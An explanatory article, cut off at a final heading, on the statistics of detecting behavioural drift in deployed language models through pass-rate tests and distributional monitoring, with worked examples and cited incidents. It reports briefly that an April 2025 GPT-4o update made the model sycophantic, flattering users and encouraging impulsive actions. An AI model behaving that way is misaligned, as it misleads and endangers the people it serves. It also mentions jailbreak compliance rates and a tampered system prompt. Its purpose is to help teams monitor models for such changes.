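# Statistical power of pass-rate tests and distributional monitoring for detecting behavioural drift in deployed models

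## What changes in a deployed model, and what a pass rate records

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI model responds to the same inputs. Most companies use such a model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends text and a model name to a provider's servers, which send text back. The response also depends on the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training), the software and chips that run them, and often a page of standing instructions that the customer never sees. The provider can change any of these without changing the model name.

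Teams that depend on a model usually monitor it by running a fixed set of tests at intervals and counting the passes. The count varies a little between runs even when nothing has changed. To interpret it, a team needs to know first which changes in behaviour would affect the count at all, and then how far the count must move before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### How a model changes behind a fixed name

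Providers retrain models that are already in service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, within a year of its launch, all under the same name. For each update, OpenAI fine-tuned the existing model by training it further on new examples, then trained it against reward scores. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had "generally looked good", and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

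Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. In a 4-bit copy, each weight takes one of sixteen values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared such copies with their originals. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) at full precision and with 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in jailbreak style, so the drop in compliance is not clearly a gain in safety. Neither an 8-bit copy nor a 4-bit copy made with a different conversion program differed significantly from the original, so a customer cannot predict how a copy will behave from the number of bits.

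A system prompt is the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, and a single edit to it can change the model's behaviour. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok gave responses that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company blamed an unauthorised modification that had bypassed its review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

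Sometimes a host redirects a model's name to a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, noticed a change in Together AI's hosted copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They found from the company's public changelog that it had redirected the name to a newer model with twice as many parameters. Many companies host the same open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), but their services differ in quantisation, safety wrappers and how much text they accept. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of such hosts, concludes that the model name is "not a sufficient operational unit".

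The best estimate of how often deployed models change comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, in which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider's address) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models. No provider confirmed a particular change, though one of those contacted replied that it makes changes regularly. The researchers set a high threshold to exclude small shifts, so the figure doesn't show how many subtle changes occurred.

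### Three serving faults at Anthropic

A fault in the serving system can change behaviour without anyone touching the weights. The best-documented case is from August and September 2025, when three such faults overlapped at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the dates:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
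|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Faulty selection of likely tokens | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

The first fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too. Anthropic began deploying the fix thirty days after the fault started and finished the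 rollout to its own platforms on September 16. It closed the incident a day later in its public status record, *Model output quality* (2025).

The other two faults were in the step that turns probabilities into text. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the serving software randomly picks one of the most likely. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so a few English-speaking users found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. This happened only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

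Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed all this for weeks. The evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a good answer. The company had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could inspect, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports pointed to no single cause.

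The first fault would have been hard to see in a pass rate. If a test suite with a 95% pass rate had been routed like customers' requests, and every misrouted request had failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the pass rate to 94.2%. In the worst hour it would have fallen to about 80%, an obvious drop, but only a suite running on the live system during that hour would have recorded it. Anthropic's announced remedies included running evaluations continuously on production systems, where a routing error can affect them.

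Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time in the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of its replies. The team had tested that line internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. It later ran a broader set, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

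### From output to pass rate

A model can produce different outputs for the same prompt $x$. Its output distribution $P(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each possible output $y$, and each run is one draw from that distribution. An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a search function or a payment system. For an agent, each draw is a whole trace, which is the recorded sequence of steps, tool calls, outputs and costs in one run.

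An evaluator is the rule, program or judge model that turns this into a pass or a fail. Write it as a function $e(x,y)$ that equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If test prompts come up with frequencies $D(x)$, the true pass rate is

$$\pi = \sum_x D(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, e(x,y),$$

and a team estimates it by the number of passes divided by the number of runs. A trace may hold forty steps and several thousand words. After the evaluator has done its work, one bit of it is left.

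A hypothetical agent handles refund requests. It has one tool that looks up an order and another that pays a refund, and the evaluator checks whether the customer received the correct refund. The agent passes 95% of its tests both before and after the provider updates the model, but the share of runs in which it looks up the order before refunding falls from 90% to 60%. The pass rate stays the same because every test ticket concerns a genuine order, so a refund paid without checking is usually still correct. A ticket with a made-up order number would expose the difference.

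Part of the problem may be that the evaluator is badly written. In *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Red Hat, 2026), Andrew Donheiser recommends that teams list the tools an agent should call for each test query, run the query eight times, and require the right choice in, say, 85% of runs. Seven correct runs out of eight would pass and five would not. If an evaluator of this kind checked for the lookup, it would record the refund agent's change as a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 60%. But someone has to think of checking the lookup beforehand, and OpenAI had not included sycophancy in its tests.

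Changes of this sort can leave real scores almost unchanged too. Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026), in *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, tested quantised models on multiple-choice questions about social groups, in which "Unknown" is the right answer only when the text leaves the matter open. One quantised version of a small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, scored 42.87% against the original's 43.31%, but its rate of stereotyped answers was 15.1 percentage points lower. It had mostly shifted to answering "Unknown", which it did 11.3 points more often where that was correct and 16.0 points more often where it was not. Since overall accuracy barely changed, accuracy on questions with a definite answer must have dropped by nearly 12 points. The size of the shift depended heavily on the prompt's wording, but its direction was the same under all five wordings tested.

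Whether that change was for the worse depends on whether one minds stereotypes more than unhelpfulness, so drift and regression need separate definitions. Behavioural drift is any change in $P(y \mid x)$, welcome or not. A regression is a change for the worse on a stated criterion, such as a lower pass rate. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, measures drift as the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate, act). It adds that a value above zero "is not itself a failure", since an update may improve things. The measure identifies requests to review. The refund agent has drifted, and it has regressed badly on checking first but not on issuing correct refunds.

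A change in users' inputs is different because it alters $D(x)$ but leaves $P(y \mid x)$ the same. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, treats silent provider updates and shifts in inputs as separate sub-classes of model drift. The two can look identical on a dashboard. Suppose the refund agent never changed, and always looked up the order for 95% of tickets about damaged goods and 45% of tickets about late deliveries. If 90% of tickets are about damaged goods and the rest are about late deliveries, the overall lookup share is 90%. If a postal strike lowers the proportion about damaged goods to 30%, the lookup share drops to 60%. That is the same fall as before, even though the model has not changed. Running both versions on the same tickets rules out this explanation, which is why drift is defined here as a change on the same inputs.

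### Deciding whether a difference is more than chance

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper interprets this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. That is possible, but a model that samples its tokens at random can also write different code on two days without having changed, and one failure is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

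Hypothesis testing is the standard way to handle this. The analyst starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and chooses a statistic, a number computed from the data that tends to be large when the null hypothesis is false. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst reports a change when the p-value falls below a threshold $\alpha$ fixed in advance, often 0.05. This threshold bounds the false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting a change when there has been none. A team that tests an unchanged model once a day at $\alpha = 0.05$ should expect up to about eighteen false alarms a year. Power is the probability of detecting a real change.

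Comparing a model before and after an update calls for a two-sample test, which takes two sets of observations and tests whether they come from the same distribution. The permutation test is the most transparent of these. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference. For the refund agent it goes like this:

1. Run the old version ten times and the new version ten times, and count lookups. Say the counts are 9 and 6, so the statistic $S$ is a difference of 3.
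2. Pool the twenty runs, deal them at random into two groups of ten, and compute the difference again.
3. Repeat this $B$ times, which gives the differences $S_1, \dots, S_B$. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } S_b \ge S}{B}.$$

With these counts, about 30% of shuffles produce a gap of three or more by chance ($\hat p \approx 0.30$), so the analyst does not report a change, even though the agent has changed a great deal. With fifty runs of each version and the same proportions (45 lookups against 30), the p-value is about 0.001. A high p-value from a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that a model has stayed the same.

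The shuffle is valid only if the runs are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Anthropic's sticky routing would violate this condition. Twenty requests from one affected user are closer to one observation than to twenty, so shuffling them individually would produce p-values that are too small. Shuffling whole users or whole conversations fixes this.

The procedure also works with statistics other than the number of lookups. Chauvin and colleagues, who track log probabilities, apply the same formula to a statistic computed from the probabilities that a model assigns to its first token, and other analysts use the length or cost of a trace. The choice of statistic determines which null hypothesis the test can reject. A test that counts passes can reject only the hypothesis that the two pass rates are equal, and for the refund agent that hypothesis is true.

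## What statistical power means for a change in behaviour

Ten runs of each version of the refund agent gave a p-value of about 0.30, and fifty runs gave about 0.001, although the agent had changed by the same amount in both cases. The larger test had more power. Power always refers to a specified change, which statisticians call the alternative. If a test reports a change whenever its statistic $S$ exceeds a threshold $c$, chosen to hold the false-alarm rate at $\alpha$, its power against an alternative $\theta$ with $n$ runs of each version is

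$$\text{power}(\theta, n, \alpha) = \Pr(S > c \mid \theta, n).$$

A claim that a test has 80% power is incomplete unless it states the size of the difference to be detected. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark of discrimination by AI agents, has a hiring test with 24 matched sets of cases. The test's power is 0.98 for detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but only 0.66 for a difference of 0.5.

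### How many runs a pass-rate test needs

Suppose the true pass rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a fall of $\delta = p_1 - p_2$, and a team runs each version $n$ times independently. The observed fall varies around $\delta$ with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With many runs, the observed fall follows a nearly normal distribution. A one-sided test, which looks only for falls, reports a change when the observed fall exceeds $z_\alpha \times SE$. Here $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, which is 1.645 for 5%. If the pass rate really has fallen by $\delta$, this happens with probability

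$$\text{power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{SE} - z_\alpha\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a power of $1-\beta$ the bracket must equal $z_\beta$, which is 0.842 for 80%. That means $\delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,SE$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{\delta^2}.$$

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this formula for regression tests on agents. For a model that starts at 90%, tested one-sided at 5%, it gives the following:

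| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Runs of each version for 80% power | Power with 155 runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 155 | 80% |
| 85% | 538 | 38% |
| 89% | about 11,600 | 9% |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Pass rates near 50% also vary more from sample to sample, so detecting a fall from 55% to 45% takes 306 runs of each version, about twice as many as detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

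Running this many trials is expensive for agents. Bhardwaj budgets about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point fall in pass rate with 90% power. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. Even 100 runs looks too low for an agent that starts at 90%, since the formula gives 214 runs of each version at the same power.

When both versions answer the same questions, the alternative hypothesis has to specify churn, the share of questions whose result changes in either direction, as well as $\delta$, because power depends on both. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ask how many questions are needed to detect a 0.2-percentage-point fall in accuracy with 95% probability, and conclude that there is no general answer. By their formula, a one-sided 5% test would need about 54,000 questions if churn were 2% and about 271,000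 if it were 10%.

### Measuring the size of a behavioural change

The refund agent's pass rate did not change, so $\delta = 0$. A test that counted lookups, which fell from 90% to 60%, would need only about 23 runs of each version by the same formula (an exact test needs somewhat more). But lookups are only one aspect of behaviour, and measuring the whole change requires comparing the old output distribution $P$ with the new one $Q$. The common measures for this rank the same changes differently by size.

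Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any event that one could define on the outputs:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |Q(y) - P(y)|.$$

No evaluator's pass rate can change by more than the total variation distance, $TV$. For the refund agent, $TV$ is at least 0.30, because the probability of the event "looked up the order" changed by that much. The power of any test based on one output can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most $TV$. A change that affects a large share of runs gives a large $TV$, regardless of what happens in those runs.

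Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures evidence:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_y Q(y) \log_2 \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

KL divergence is the average number of bits of evidence per run that the outputs come from the new version, for an analyst who knows both distributions. The fall in lookups from 90% to 60% gives 0.45 bits per run. A fall from 65% to 35% has the same total variation but gives only 0.27 bits, because skipping the lookup was already common. The evidence adds up over independent runs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses KL divergence this way, as a budget of information that grows with each human judgment of two models' answers.

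KL divergence is very sensitive to new behaviour. If an agent that never deleted customer records starts doing so in one run out of a thousand, total variation is only 0.001, but KL divergence is infinite, because a single deletion would prove that the behaviour had changed. The analyst would still need about 1,600 runs for an 80% chance of seeing one. A finite sample also can't show that the old probability was exactly zero, so an estimate of KL divergence depends heavily on the probability assigned to behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

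Mahalanobis distance applies to numbers rather than to outputs directly. Suppose a team summarises each trace as a behavioural fingerprint, a vector of quantities such as length, cost and tool frequencies. If the average fingerprint moves from $\mu_P$ to $\mu_Q$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix (how the quantities vary together from run to run), the distance is

$$D_M = \sqrt{(\mu_Q - \mu_P)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_Q - \mu_P)}.$$

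With one quantity, this distance is the difference in standard deviations that *AgentFairBench* uses. With several, the distance is larger when a change goes against their usual correlation. For example, if the number of steps and the cost of a run have a correlation of 0.9, an update that raises both averages by half a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.51. An update that raises the average steps by half a standard deviation and lowers the average cost by as much gives a distance of 2.24, because long, cheap runs used to be rare. The distance compares only averages, so it could stay at zero if half the runs became much longer and half much shorter.

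### Alarm counts, false alarms and importance

The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found are a count of alarms. That count says little about power, because nobody knows how many changes there were to find. If a share $c$ of comparisons contains a real change, then

$$\text{alarm rate} = c \times \text{power} + (1-c) \times \alpha.$$

Measuring a test's power requires knowing when a change occurred, because the overall alarm rate also depends on how often changes occur. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm rate of 12.5% could come from a test with 80% power if a tenth of comparisons contain a change, or from one with 35% power if a quarter do. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) introduced changes deliberately by fine-tuning models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers.

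Kaplan also compared pairs of samples from the same model. On questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, which matches the expected 5%. A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a test can detect change, because a program that always reported "no change" would have no false alarms and zero power. With a fixed number of runs, lowering the false-alarm rate also lowers power. If a team with 155 runs of each version tightens $\alpha$ from 5% to 1%, its power to detect a fall in pass rate from 90% to 80% drops from 80% to 57%.

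Detecting a change also doesn't show that it matters. On about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant 0.3-point fall in the accuracy of a large Llama model when the software stored part of its working memory at 8 bits. They point out that a slightly less accurate model can still be worth using if it runs more cheaply. Bhardwaj tries to build importance into the test by reporting a regression only when the result is significant and the observed fall is at least $\delta$. But if the true fall is exactly $\delta$, the observed fall is smaller than $\delta$ about half the time, so power can't rise much above 50% however many runs the team does. Bhardwaj's theorem guaranteeing a power of $1-\beta$ holds only for the significance test.

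When a test has low power, its significant results also exaggerate the true change. With 155 runs of each version, an observed fall must exceed about 5.7 points to be significant, so if the true fall is one point, any significant fall will overstate it more than fivefold. A similar effect may explain why a fall that Kaplan measured was smaller on new questions. In a preliminary run, harmful fine-tuning reduced aligned answers about self-interest by about 18 points. Kaplan had chosen that topic partly because the shift was large, and the fall on new questions was 12 points.

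### When a test finds nothing

The ten-run comparison of the refund agent did not reach significance, but a rough 95% confidence interval for the change in lookups runs from a 6-point rise to a 66-point fall. The result is therefore consistent with either no change or a very large drop.

A negative result is more reassuring when the test has more power. It multiplies the odds of a particular change, relative to no change, by $(1-\text{power})/(1-\alpha)$. With 155 runs of each version, a negative result cuts the odds of a fall from 90% to 80% by a factor of nearly five. It cuts the odds of a fall from 90% to 89% by only about 4%, so a team worried about one-point falls learns almost nothing from it.

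Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to safety tests in which no prompt draws a harmful output. If the true rate of harm is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, so the same result is very weak evidence about rare failures.

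Some tests have too little data to detect a change of any size. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect the limits of their authorisation, uses an exact test that counts only the scenarios whose results differ between two conditions. With five such scenarios, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$, which occurs when all five differ in the same direction. The test therefore has zero power at the 5% level.

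A confidence interval is more informative here than a verdict of significant or not significant. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of memories passed from one model to another, found a difference of 0.009 in one comparison of 172 cases, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.033. It estimates that 80% power would require a true difference of about 0.033, and concludes that an undetectably small effect explains the data at least as well as no effect. *JudgeSense* (2026), which studies how a judge model's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions, labels a comparison underpowered when its smallest detectable effect exceeds the effect it found. For a standard test at the 5% level with 80% power, this label only means that the estimate is within about 2.8 standard errors of zero, which the p-value already shows. It is better to compare the smallest detectable effect with the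 smallest change that would matter. To claim that nothing important has changed, a team needs an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference lies within a margin set in advance.

### What counts as an independent observation

All these calculations assume that $n$ counts independent runs. Test suites often contain several paraphrases of one question, or several reruns of one prompt, and their results tend to agree. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two results from the same group (the intraclass correlation). The variance of an average over $m$ such results is

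$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one result. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size.

Suppose a team gives each version of the refund agent its own 31 tickets and runs each ticket five times. If $\rho = 0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the 155 runs per version give about as much information as 52 independent runs. Treating all 155 as independent raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 17%. Correcting the standard error brings the rate back to 5%, but the power to detect a fall from 90% to 80% is then about 42%, rather than the 80% that 155 independent runs would give.

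Measured correlations are often large enough to have this effect. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 answers to 120 prompts, and with $\rho = 0.258$ they were worth about 407 independent answers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge each item ten times. On the half of their comparison where correct and incorrect answers were equally common, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of ratings for one item can never exceed $1/\rho$, so more reruns would barely help. Correlation between questions that share a source also reduces precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping the questions in DROP, a reading test, by passage tripled the standard error.

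The design effect can mislead when both versions answer the same prompts, as they should in a test for drift. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels in the comparison. Miller's formula for the variance of the average difference, with $n$ independent prompts and $K$ runs of each version on each prompt, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right).$$

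The $\sigma^2$ terms are the average run-to-run variances of the two versions, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true change differs from prompt to prompt. Reruns reduce only the run-to-run part of the variance. In Miller's example with 198 prompts, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited reruns would lower it only to about 6.6 points.

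How much reruns help therefore depends on which part of the noise is larger. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models problem by problem and averaging reruns reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. A true difference of exactly the size needed would reach significance only about half the time. Reruns may help less in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which compared 27 separately developed versions of the software around a model before and after revision, and could detect a change of about 6.5 points. It estimates that unlimited reruns would lower this only to 5.9 points, though under a different assumption about the noise the figure would be 2.1.

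Whether reruns count as separate evidence depends on the claim. Under the null hypothesis that the model behaves as before on every prompt in the suite, $\omega^2$ is zero. If the reruns are independent, an analyst can then shuffle the version labels within each prompt and treat every run as an observation. *Who Gets Named* uses this kind of shuffle to compare models. A low p-value would show that behaviour has changed somewhere in the suite. A claim about the average change on similar prompts that customers might send needs many independent prompts, because a hundred reruns of one ticket give no information about other tickets. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. Kaplan makes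 the broader kind of claim, so the analysis resamples the 30 questions in each set rather than their 180 paraphrases (six per question).

Evaluators also add noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that included the choice of judge model and the wording of its instructions. Adding test items does not reduce the error from those choices. This finding concerns the level of a score. A before-and-after comparison is less affected because, Kaplan argues, mistakes cancel if the same judge makes them on both versions. They do not cancel if the judge model changes between the two measurements, or if the new version's outputs differ in a way that the judge misreads.

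## Why a pass-rate test cannot detect a change that leaves the pass rate alone

The refund agent passes 95% of its tests before and after the update, but it now looks up the order in 60% of runs, down from 90%. No pass-rate test can detect this change, however many runs it uses. By contrast, a test with low power to detect a one-point fall in the pass rate will detect that fall if the sample is large enough.

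### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The test uses nothing except the pass/fail verdicts.
2. Runs are independent, and each one draws its prompt at random from the same suite, so the probability of any sequence of verdicts depends only on the two versions' pass rates.
3. The change leaves the pass rate as it was.

Suppose the old version has a true pass rate of $\pi$ and passes $k$ of its $n$ runs, and the new version has a true pass rate of $\pi'$ and passes $k'$ of $n$. The probability of any particular sequence of verdicts with those totals is

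$$\pi^{k}(1-\pi)^{n-k}\;\pi'^{\,k'}(1-\pi')^{n-k'}.$$

If $\pi' = \pi$, every sequence has the same probability as it would have if the model had not changed at all. Any rule that turns verdicts into a decision must then report a change equally often in both cases:

$$\Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{drift}) = \Pr(\text{report} \mid \text{no change}) \le \alpha.$$

This holds for every $n$ and every kind of rule, including a Bayesian comparison, a sequential test that stops early, and a classifier trained on the order of passes and failures.

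When a change leaves the pass rate alone, the power of a pass-rate test equals its false-alarm rate, which can be anything up to $\alpha$, although people often say it is zero. Bhardwaj did measure a power of 0.00 in experiments with agents built on four models, both for a test with 100 runs and for a sequential test that stopped after 22 runs on average. Every run in both samples had passed, so there was no difference in pass rate to detect.

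Adding a third verdict of "inconclusive" doesn't help. In Bhardwaj's procedure, a version passes when the p-value is at least $\alpha$ and the test has enough power to detect a fall in the pass rate. With 150 runs of each version, that power reaches 90% for a fall from 95% to 85%. The procedure would therefore pass the changed refund agent in about 95% of checks.

A test that counts lookups gives a very different result. A team that doesn't know what the provider changed has no reason to look only for falls, so take a two-sided test at the 5% level. It reports a change when the lookup shares differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated as if both versions shared the pooled rate of 75%. With 20 runs of each version, the threshold is a difference of 0.268. The true difference is 0.30, and the observed one varies around it with a standard error of 0.128, so the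 power is about $\Phi((0.30-0.268)/0.128) \approx 0.60$. The same kind of test on passes does no better with more runs:

| Runs of each version | Lookup test reports a change | Pass-rate test reports a change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 4% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 5% |

The last column rises slightly because the test is conservative when the expected number of failures is only one or two. An unchanged agent would produce the same column.

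### How much evidence a verdict discards

The same reasoning extends to changes that move the pass rate a little. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the old and new distributions over tickets and traces together, and let $P_e$ and $Q_e$ be the distributions of the verdict alone. The data-processing inequality states that

$$D(Q_e \,\|\, P_e) \le D(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. As Luccioli explains in *Information theory in Lean* (2025), processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart. The inequality also covers a judge model whose verdicts are partly random, provided the same judge marks both versions.

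The standard proof, given in the lecture notes MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficient statistic. Continuity of divergence and mutual information*, splits the divergence into two parts. For a verdict $v$ computed from the trace,

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = D(Q_e \,\|\, P_e) + \sum_{v} Q_e(v)\, D\big(Q(\cdot \mid v) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid v)\big).$$

The sum on the right measures how far the new passing traces differ from the old passing traces, and the new failing traces from the old failing ones. It can't be negative, which proves the inequality. It is also the evidence a team discards when it records only whether each trace passed or failed.

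For the refund agent, suppose that a lookup makes no difference to whether a refund on a genuine order is correct. The runs then divide like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order, passed | 85.5% | 57% |
| Did not look it up, passed | 9.5% | 38% |
| Looked up the order, failed | 4.5% | 3% |
| Did not look it up, failed | 0.5% | 2% |

The evaluator merges the first two rows into one outcome with a probability of 95%, and the last two into another with a probability of 5%, for both versions. Without this merging, each run supplies 0.45 bits of evidence for telling the versions apart, so 20 runs supply about 9 bits. With it, the runs supply no evidence, no matter how many there are.

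If the update had also lowered the pass rate from 95% to 94%, the verdicts would provide only 0.0014 bits of evidence per run. A one-sided pass-rate test would need about 6,400 runs of each version to detect that fall with 80% power, whereas a test on lookups needs about 23.

The inequality limits what the best possible test can achieve, but it doesn't imply that a test on complete outputs will beat a test on verdicts in practice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) discusses tests based on a distance between two output distributions, computed from chosen features of the outputs. If the only feature is whether an output passes an automated check, the distance can be zero even when the distributions differ. A test that looks for exact matches between whole outputs can detect any difference given enough samples, but a small sample of long texts may contain no two identical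 outputs, which gives the test little evidence of whether the distributions differ. A good monitor discards most of the text and keeps the features that are likely to change.

### When every run passes

A later fall in the pass rate is also hard to detect with a pass-rate test if the old version passed every run. Even if it passed all 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3%, since a model that fails 2.95% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 100 runs in a row ($0.9705^{100} \approx 0.05$).

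Now suppose $k$ of the new version's 100 runs fail. Fisher's exact test, which Bhardwaj offers as one way to compare pass rates, asks how often all $k$ failures would land among the new version's runs if the version labels were arbitrary:

$$p = \binom{100}{k} \Big/ \binom{200}{k}.$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five failures to detect a fall in the pass rate, because four give a p-value of 0.061 and five give 0.030. If the new version's true failure rate is 3%, it will produce five or more failures only 18% of the time. The failure rate would have to be about 6.6% for the test to have 80% power.

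More runs do help here, because the pass rate has changed. If the old version never fails and the new one fails 1% of the time, about 670 runs of each version give 80% power. But that is a lot of runs, and making the tests harder is often better.

Suppose the quality of an output follows a normal distribution, and an output passes if its quality exceeds a threshold four standard deviations below the average. An update lowers average quality by one standard deviation. The failure rate rises from about 0.003% to 0.13%, and a one-sided pass-rate test needs about 5,000 runs of each version to detect this with 80% power. With the threshold at the old average, the same update raises the failure rate from 50% to 84%, and about 21 runs of each version are enough. A test on the quality scores would need about 14.

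Harder tests of the same kind would not help detect the change in the refund agent. A complicated partial refund is harder than a simple refund, but if the order is genuine, the agent may still pass without doing the lookup.

Both problems may affect Bhardwaj's experiment. A clean record over 100 runs is consistent with an unchanged pass rate, but also with a drop of one or two percentage points that the test had little chance of detecting.

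### Runs that are not independent

The argument fails if the verdicts depend on one another. Bhardwaj lists several ways this can happen, including providers caching replies to identical inputs and model updates arriving during a test.

If the refund agent's provider starts caching so that each verdict repeats for ten runs in a row, the true pass rate is still 95%, but 100 runs contain only ten independent verdicts. All ten are passes about 60% of the time, giving the new version a perfect score. A two-sided test comparing these runs with 100 independent runs of the old version would indicate a change about 61% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of those results would indicate an improvement.

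A pass-rate test can therefore react to a change that leaves the pass rate alone, but only by wrongly indicating that the pass rate has changed. A test for clusters of failures would identify the caching more reliably. Neither test would detect the missing lookups, because they do not affect how verdicts depend on one another. Bhardwaj proposes varying the sampling settings between runs, randomising their order, and finishing each test within the provider's usual interval between updates.

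### Keeping the verdict for each item

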